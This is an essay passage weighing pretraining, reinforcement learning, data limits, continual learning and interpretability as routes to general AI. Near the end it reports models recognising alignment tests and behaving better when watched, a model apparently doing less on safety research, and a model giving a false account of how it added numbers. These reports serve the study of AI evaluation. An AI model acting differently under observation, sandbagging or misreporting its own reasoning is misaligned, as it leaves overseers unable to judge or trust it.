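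Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch, though. When a program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even random play produces rewards. A language model that generated random tokens would almost never produce a proof, so it would almost never receive a reward for one.

Scoring a model's answers with a checker resolves the logical part of Sutton's objection, because there is then a right thing to say. The base model's success rate then measures how good its initial beliefs are. Sutton's historical argument still stands as a forecast that methods learning only from experience will eventually win. Patel largely accepts this forecast, though he compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to reach what comes after them.

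Patel also claims that imitation is simply RL with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and earns a reward for how well it predicted the real one. This overlooks the main advantage of imitation, which is that text shows the model good moves it would not have tried. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a billion, its loss is about 20.7 and pretraining immediately pushes the probability up. A learner that had to guess the token to get any reward would almost never find it.

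Patel put a related objection to Amodei, suggesting that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to give RL enough variety for the model to generalise, as the web did for pretraining, rather than to teach every skill. He also thinks it is misleading to compare pretraining with a child's learning, because a brain starts with structure supplied by evolution and a language model starts with random weights. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning in a lifetime. He grants that models' need for trillions of words is a puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter.

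### A task where prediction learns the method and reward selects it

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a task that shows what each stage of training contributes. Each problem is a row of 50 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A quarter of the training examples include a worked solution that gives the running product after each number. The rest give only the answer.

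The researchers trained a small transformer on millions of these examples by next-token prediction. When it always chose the most probable next token, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. After a tiny amount of further training with GRPO, the model was right every time, and its answers had grown from one number to 50.

The worked solutions are easy to learn because each step multiplies only two numbers, while finding the product of all 50 in one step is extremely hard. The model therefore learned to copy the mixture in its data. When it drew its tokens at random from its predictions, it wrote a correct worked solution 25% of the time and a one-number guess 75% of the time. The guesses were right half the time, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. When it always chose the most probable token, it produced only one-number guesses, because worked solutions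 made up less than a third of the data.

Reward changes the mixture. All the worked solutions are right but only half the guesses are, so keeping just the right answers doubles the odds of a worked solution. If p is its share before a round of training, the share afterwards is

2p / (1 + p)

One round raises the share of worked solutions from 25% to 40%, above the threshold of a third. Reaching that threshold takes nine rounds from a starting share of one in a thousand, and only 29 from one in a billion. But at one in a billion, the model would have to write about a billion answers before producing its first worked solution. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the method is efficient unless worked solutions are exponentially rare.

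In this task, the model learned the method from the data and learned to use it through reward. Better prediction would not have led the model to stop guessing, because most of the data consisted of guesses without working. Still, prediction could in principle have solved the task by teaching the model to give the product directly. The model eventually learned to do this in pretraining when the rows had only 11 or 12 numbers, but with 50 it would have needed an unreasonable number of examples.

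Reinforcement learning also failed when the model had not first learned enough from prediction. If GRPO started too early, the answers got longer without becoming correct. In a similar test with multiplication, a model whose data included worked solutions for only 10% of seven-digit problems did not learn the method in any of three runs, even after RL.

Real models may gain more than this. The team trained a Llama model on school mathematics with few worked solutions. With RL, it quickly matched a model that had seen worked solutions for every problem, then surpassed it. Its later answers differed from those in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers suspect it was drawing on its pretraining.

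### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL only selects among methods a base model already has, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing pass@k before and after RL.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 1%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the first.

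Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

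The base model may have reached some correct answers by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing evenly would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. The model had produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing is less of a concern for the coding results, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

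They also tested distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested. This result is just as important for the argument about data, because imitation broadened what the model could do, which reward mostly failed to do in these experiments.

Other teams dispute how general the result is. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues found lasting gains at large k when they also judged the reasoning, and that the ProRL project found such gains after longer training on more varied tasks. The paper attributes much of the gain in its own short mathematics run to format. A model whose prompt had suppressed its reasoning came close to the RL model's large-k results once it could reason in its usual way.

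*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a model can still be learning when its pass@256 falls. After training, the model could solve some problems that the base model couldn't, but it could no longer solve some others. Training on problems the model already solved often did the most damage.

Cheng and colleagues found both effects. Training on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average against 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new to the base model, since a strategy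 it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The largest comparison, Yang's (2026) *What Outcome RL Buys*, found little sign that reinforcement learning (RL) lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. Yang compared 20 released models with the versions they started from. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished within it. When the limit was long enough, the trained models were mainly more reliable. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5% remained in that category after Yang sampled more answers or read the existing ones. But all these starting models already reasoned at length, and distillation had widened their abilities, which may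 have left less for RL to add.

Other evidence also suggests that much of the gain comes from bringing out existing abilities. Yang cites studies in which a single training example produced most of the gain from a full dataset. In other studies Yang cites, meaningless rewards worked surprisingly well, as coin flips did for Che's household agent.

Using old abilities more reliably can still make a great difference on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success on each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. No practical pass@k test would have shown that the base model could finish the task, even though it could do every step. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar effect on a small scale. RL widened the set of problems that a 7-billion-parameter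 model could solve when one search depended on the result of another, but not when it only had to reason. Fine-tuning on the same problems narrowed the set.

So the disagreement is partly about what counts as new behaviour. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that RL sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. That fits most of these results and the arithmetic, since reward can add the most where the model succeeds only occasionally.

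### How the gains grow with computation

Yue's models had received little RL by later standards. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours studying what happens with more. They describe progress with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after C hours of computation, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the computation needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

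The estimated ceiling for the best recipe was 61%. Suppose a model starts at 25%, with M = 5,000 hours and B = 1 (these three numbers are invented). It reaches 43% after 5,000 hours, 57.7% after 50,000 and 59.3% after 100,000, so the second 50,000 hours add only 1.6 percentage points.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. This partly answers Patel's complaint to Amodei that nobody had published a scaling law for RL. But each curve applies to only one model and one set of training data, and the main test used unseen mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems.

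The ceiling also depends on more than what the base model knows. Calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and starting with a bigger model helped even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Khatri's work, notes that a larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL computation. Putting more computation into the starting model can therefore reduce the amount needed for later RL, as Patel would expect. However, the curve tracks average success, so it can't show whether extra RL enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

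### Reward during pretraining

The division between learning from text and learning from reward is becoming less clear. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, apply RL to ordinary text. Before predicting a token, the model writes a short thought, and the reward is how much the thought helps:

reward = ln p(next token | text so far and thought) − ln p(next token | text so far)

A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the second probability. If a thought about dogs raises the probability of "postman" from 0.10 to 0.20, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is −0.69. The reward is calculated from the probability of the real next token, so no one has to write a checker.

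The team compared this with ordinary pretraining on the same text, starting from a base model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then gave every version the same fine-tuning and RL. The scores are averages across math and science tests.

| Extra pretraining | Score before later training | Score after later training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

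Later training halved RLP's advantage but didn't remove it. Writing thoughts takes extra computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave ordinary prediction 35 times as much data to compensate, and they report that RLP still did better. With RLP, a 12-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 42.8 to 61.3, although its score on one contest fell from 70.6 to 57.2.

RLP meets part of Sutton's demand, because the model takes an action by generating a thought and then gets feedback on whether it worked. But the thought doesn't change the text, so this training teaches the model to reason about what people wrote rather than about how its actions would affect the world.

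### Proofs as a test case

Sutton accepts that a proof is a real goal, but he regards mathematics as a kind of calculation, separate from learning about the physical world. In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October on one such proof, which human experts had since worked through. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers.

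*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

These results refute the idea that a system that starts by imitating people can only repeat what people have already worked out. They are also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Yue's result, since no base model would write 17 million valid lines in any feasible number of attempts. They fit the account in which RL makes individual steps reliable and a program combines them, keeping what the checker accepts. We can't tell from the proofs how much of the skill came from reward, or how much Alpöge contributed.

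They blur Sutton's distinction but don't refute it. Searching for a proof involves more than calculation, because there are far too many possible steps to try them all. The system has to estimate which approaches tend to work, and it can improve those estimates by trying them, much as an experimenter would. But a failed proof has few consequences, the rules never change, and Lean can check exactly whether a proof is correct. Someone learning how a new drug behaves in patients has none of these advantages.

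### From checkable tasks to the rest

Most goals have no automatic checker like Lean. Amodei's case for general intelligence therefore depends on skill spreading from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. He told Patel, without giving measurements, that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" of this kind and that he is almost certain it will continue. He worries that skill might spread to many tasks but not all.

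The published evidence is mixed on whether RL training in one subject helps in others. Yang's models had trained almost entirely on mathematics, but all 16 whose starting models already finished their answers within the length limit became more reliable at physics. Cheng and colleagues found that when two models trained on the same mathematics problems, often one improved on other subjects while the other got worse. They argue that RL strengthens the strategies that succeed in training, which helps if a new task needs the same strategies and hurts if it needs different ones. Many of these tests have definite answers, so they are better evidence about transfer between subjects than about transfer to work that nobody can easily check.

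The Riemann proof succeeded only on the part of the job that could be checked. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it explains anything. This is only one proof, though, and it may have no short explanation.

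METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how fast models are improving, but mostly on tasks whose results can be checked. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

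*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. If so, models are already useful in research, which includes plenty of work that is hard to check. But they could be speeding it up mainly by writing and testing code. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the published figures don't separate the effect of RL from that of better pretraining.

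In Epoch's tests on real work, two models with similar benchmark scores did work of very different quality, so skill on benchmarks and skill at real work may not rise together.

### Separating data from reward

To isolate what reward adds, researchers could start with a base model trained on text that they can inspect and that contains no records of agents. They would write problems in an invented formal system, so that no solution could appear in the text, and use a checker that accepts only complete derivations. They would estimate the base model's success rate on each problem from a very large number of attempts, then train some copies of the model with RL and others with further pretraining, using the same amount of computation for each.

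If reinforcement learning (RL) mainly selects among methods the base model already has, its gains should be largest on problems the base model occasionally solves, and should vanish as its success rate there approaches zero. If RL also teaches new methods, practice on easier problems should let the model solve harder ones that the base model never solved, using steps that the base model almost never writes. Testing single steps as well as whole problems would show whether an apparently new ability is a combination of old ones.

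Transfer needs a different test, with human judges, because it involves work that a computer can't check. Researchers could train three models with the same amount of RL, one on a single checkable subject, one on ten and one on a hundred, and then have each model plan real laboratory experiments. Scientists would carry out the plans without knowing which model wrote them. If Amodei is right, the plans should work better as the training gets broader. If Sutton is right, a model that had practised in a laboratory and seen the results of its own plans should do much better than all three.

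## Whether the supply of data and fixed weights limit this route

Even if the advocates of scale are right that a good enough predictor, with reinforcement learning added, would be generally intelligent, developers could still fail to build one. They might run out of training text. And because a model's weights stay fixed while it works, it might never learn what people learn by doing a particular job.

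### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later revised with figures for 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The median estimate, allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text isn't worth training on, so the estimate of usable text counts only 10% to 40% of it. That amount is then multiplied by three to five, because models can usefully train on the same text more than once. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving about 400 trillion usable tokens.

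The largest training sets at the time had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a forecast of computing power and concluded that a single training run would use the whole stock of text by about 2028. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the group's own summary, gives an 80% chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. It could happen about a year earlier if developers train each model on more text than the scaling law recommends, as they often do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

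The forecast still looks plausible. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a twelfth of the usable stock of 400 trillion. If training sets grew 2.4 times a year from that size, they would reach the full stock in just under three years. But running out of new data might matter little. Under the corrected scaling law, going from 33 trillion to 400 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.014, because the part of the loss that comes from limited data is already small. This estimate is rough because the law is based on much smaller training runs.

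More human text exists outside the public web. Social media and private messages would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues expect the extra text to delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using it would seriously violate people's privacy. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

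### Making the text go further

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. In experiments reported by Villalobos and colleagues, Muennighoff's team found that repeating text, or adding computer code, could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. The model learns less from each pass than from the one before. The team estimated that repetition can make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size at most. Reaching the top of that range would take far more passes than the one to four developers typically use.

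Choosing better text also helps. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest text cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for the newest recipe.

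Most of that gain probably came from better text rather than more text. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, enough for about 6 billion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so even the 2019 collection, with 9 billion tokens, had more text than they needed. The result may not carry over to leading models, which use up to ten million times as much computation. Patel and Han suspect that large models have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also point out that one can improve a fixed collection only so far.

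Synthetic data, which models generate, has no such limit. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on model output can start to produce repetitive and unrealistic text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry, which proves geometry theorems, trained only on synthetic data. For ordinary language, Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence mixed. Patel and Han say that the leading labs clearly use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test whether it can replace human text.

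The usefulness of synthetic data depends heavily on its quality. The Qwen team's agent improved when it practised on responses from an accurate simulator, but not when the simulator was less accurate.

Agents also create new data when they act, because real software responds to their actions. In the ECHO experiments, agents mostly did better when they also trained to predict those responses. The supply of this data grows as people use agents more, and the data records what actions cause, which ordinary text often leaves out. So far, though, it mostly covers software.

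### Whether pretraining has run its course

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He said that data is finite and that he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Days later he clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements but thinks "something important" will still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

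A year earlier, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had gone further and written that the models had reached a point of diminishing returns. This view still has support. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* on 10 November that Stanford's long-running study of AI had found that scaling was hitting limits.

Twelve days later, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year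 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that models began to produce a steady stream of original results on open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), reports that an unreleased model has reached 0.732. If OpenAI calculates loss per token with natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token has risen from 40% with GPT-4 to 48% with the unreleased model.

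*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes these figures as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains. They do show that for 2026, but they also suggest that Sutskever described the preceding years fairly accurately. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

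A shortage of text may not explain the flat years. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released during that period, had a clearly lower loss, about the same as GPT-5.5's a year later. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the flat years to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Training a model with a hundred times GPT-4's computation would have taken about 800,000 chips running for months, but OpenAI had an estimated 500,000 in total.

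There are also reasons to be cautious about the recent fall, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The sample might also include code written by earlier models, which could be unusually easy for newer models to predict.

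Marcus's claim was always true in one sense, since under the scaling law each further drop in loss takes many times more computation. But if he meant that the gains would soon be too small to matter, he was wrong. In 2026, AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics, and the loss fell faster than at any other time in OpenAI's published record.

Sutskever's claim is harder to check, because the published losses don't show what caused them to fall. If developers found better ways to train, that is the kind of research he called for, and he mentioned improved pretraining as one possible way forward. If they mainly used more computation, he underestimated scale. METR, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, attributes a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computation, which favours the first explanation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight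 models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among open models with equally good base models, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier.

### Why people need so much less

Even if there is enough text, models use it very inefficiently. A child who heard 150 words a minute for 12 hours every day until the age of 18, a deliberately generous assumption, would hear about 710 million words. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 26 trillion words at 0.8 words per token.

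26 trillion / 710 million ≈ 37,000

The model therefore read at least 37,000 times as many words as the child heard. The comparison leaves out what the child saw, touched and did, none of which text can supply.

Amodei replies that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and learning in a lifetime, which suggests that much of the extra training text makes up for what a brain has at birth. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent vision, much of which may come from evolution. He thinks the explanation fails for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He told Patel that if people still learn these skills quickly and reliably, they may simply have a better way of learning.

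The two views can be partly reconciled, because evolution could have produced that better way of learning. The dispute then depends on whether anyone can copy it. Replacing knowledge built up over millions of years might take trillions of words, but a better learning method might be a fairly short program. Sutskever said he had ideas about the method but couldn't discuss them. He also allowed that neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the method harder to copy.

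Inefficient learning matters less when a developer can train a model once and then copy it for millions of users, but it is a bigger problem when examples are scarce. A new employee learns in a week how one small firm prepares its invoices, while the internet has trillions of words about programming but perhaps none about that firm's invoices.

### A world too big to store

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that go on learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, they base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis:

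1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents.
2. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a crude approximation.
3. The most useful approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.
4. An agent therefore has to go on learning wherever it finds itself.

Sutton says language models fail this test because their weights never change while people use them. He finds it strange that anyone would expect expert-level work from a system that has stopped learning. Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years many learn to do it by watching their feet, as their brains replace something that had been true for decades.

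Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. A program that generates data is small, so the world it describes is also small and will leave out things like wear in a robot's motors or what an investor is thinking. Javed objects that people have to decide which synthetic data is good, and asks who would make it if the engineers at every AI company went on holiday. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, someone would first have to work out what the right data looked like, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could discover this itself.

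His interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers built those simulators and corrected them whenever they failed to match real roads. He and Sutton do not object to simulators that an agent learns from its own experience, because the agent can then correct them.

The argument about holidays is getting weaker. Huxiu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed on their own 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and that OpenAI's coding agent contributed ideas for pretraining. AI systems may soon be able to choose and test synthetic data themselves. The Qwen team's simulator falls between the two kinds that Javed describes, because it learned from records of real software but didn't correct itself as the agent practised.

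Updating the weights during use creates another problem, catastrophic forgetting. A network that adjusts all its weights to fit one new example damages what it has already learned. Sutton considers this "totally curable" and proposes two changes. First, the network would learn a separate learning speed for each weight, so that most weights barely change when new data arrives. Second, training would keep adding new units with random weights, because an ordinary network gradually loses its initial variety and, with it, the ability to learn. Sutton's group published an algorithm for the second change, continual backpropagation, in *Nature*.

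Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, and he expects it to perform worse at first. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton points out that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so the company would need to be able to run such a mind on 2,000 watts today. Neither Javed nor Sutton offered results from such a system.

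Developers already update some models while they are in use. Javed mentions the coding tool Cursor, which collects data from many users and retrains its autocomplete model on all of it at once. He considers this an inefficient form of continual learning because no single user can teach the model something specific.

### What context can do instead

The big world hypothesis supports continued learning, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights. Huang suggested keeping the skills that everyone needs in the weights and what is particular to one user in the context. Javed agreed that some knowledge can be kept in the context, but said the weights must be able to change too.

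Amodei thinks context may be nearly enough. He told Patel in early 2026 that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. A programmer might need six months to learn a large codebase, he said, whereas a model reads it into its context and starts work. He also said he doesn't often hear people complain that Claude lacks experience at their company.

Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code serves as a written memory. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and most of what they learn isn't written down. He has tried to build tools for much simpler jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models do these jobs at about seven out of ten, but he can't coach them to improve as he could a person.

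An editor who takes in the equivalent of 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through a million tokens, or about 800,000 words, in less than seven working days, and around 19 million tokens in six months. Context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, but Patel said they had grown much more slowly since, and that people noticed models getting worse with very long contexts. Amodei regards both as engineering problems. Developers have to train on longer contexts and find enough memory to serve them.

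An agent can also keep notes and reread only what it needs. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did well with only its own notes and almost perfectly when the software also preserved its reasoning, although its weights never changed. A model can therefore learn the rules of an unfamiliar game with fixed weights, and much of the apparent inability to learn came from a shortage of memory.

Learning a job is harder than learning a short game with fixed rules. An employee builds up experience over months, and much of it is judgement that is hard to put into notes. Context also can't easily give a model a skill it lacks altogether, just as reading about the violin doesn't teach anyone to play it.

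Advocates of scale are looking to continual learning as well as context. Amodei said there was a good chance developers would solve it within a year or two, though he thinks models can get most of the way to general intelligence without it. Sutskever gives it a larger role. He pictures a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn any profession on the job. He thinks the success of pretraining misled people into expecting a finished mind that can already do everything, which no human can.

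### Six months on the job

Settling the dispute over fixed weights would take a long experiment. Researchers could put three copies of one model into the same real job for six months, alongside newly hired people. The first copy would start each day with no memory of earlier days. The second would keep its notes and as long a context as developers can provide. The third would have the same notes and context, and would also update its weights each night from that day's events. Halfway through, the employer would change some of the job's rules.

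If Amodei is right, the second copy should do about as well as the third. Sutton and Javed would expect the third to pull ahead over the months, most clearly after the rules change and old notes become misleading. Testing all three on unrelated work at the end would show whether the nightly updates had made the third copy forget anything.

To test whether the supply of human text is a hard limit, researchers could train a series of models on a fixed amount of human writing and increasing amounts of synthetic data. They would test each model on human writing published after the training data was collected, and on tasks whose answers no program can check. If results on both kept improving, the supply of human text would not be a hard limit. If the models improved only at mathematics and code, it would still limit progress on other tasks. OpenAI could help sooner by publishing how much of the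 2026 fall in loss came from computation, new text, synthetic data and better methods.

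## What the opacity of language models prevents us from knowing

Even with unlimited text and a model that never stopped learning, nobody could fully explain what the model had learned. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and record every number it calculates as it writes a sentence, but that record doesn't show what the numbers are for. A programmer can usually explain why a line of code is there, but training sets a model's weights without recording a reason for any of them. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of language models on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

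### What people mean by a black box

Peter Voss, who promotes a rival system, calls language models "inscrutable" and considers this a weakness in them as a route to general intelligence (Voss, in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*). His complaint treats three problems as one.

A language model's answers don't show whether it uses the method it describes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how it got there, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its internal activity showed a different method. One set of calculations estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The paper explains that the model learned to describe addition by imitating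 explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Because both methods give 95, nobody could have discovered the difference from the answer alone.

Developers also can't reliably repair a fault they can't locate. Some try to remove hazardous knowledge from models using methods known as unlearning. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who only checked the model's answers would think the repair had worked.

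Two systems with different goals behave identically when the same action serves both goals, so good behaviour may not show which goal a system has, or whether it has one. OpenAI could measure how much less GPT-6 Astra did when it thought it was doing safety research, but couldn't establish the exact cause.

### Whether behaviour is evidence enough

One reply is that brains are opaque too. Patients rely on a surgeon's training and record without seeing a scan of the surgeon's brain, and it seems unfair to ask more of a language model.

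This reply is mostly right about judging ability. Rosenblueth's definition of purpose refers only to behaviour, and we can see that Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games without reading its weights. A proof that passes Lean's checks is valid whatever produced it.

The reply is weaker when people want to predict what a system will do in a situation they haven't tested. A teacher who sees a child do ten sums correctly can guess how the child will handle the eleventh, because the teacher knows how children add and where they go wrong. People have much less experience with language models, and that experience goes out of date quickly. A model's mistakes can also affect more people than a surgeon's, which affect one patient at a time, because a developer can release the same model to millions of people in a day.

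A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be different.

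### How researchers traced a rhyme

The best-known example of how interpretability works comes from the same study, in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

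To check, the researchers first needed units they could interpret. Each neuron in a network calculates one number, and a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to use 30 million artificial units, called features, to reproduce what the neurons do. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages in which it is active and looks for what they have in common.

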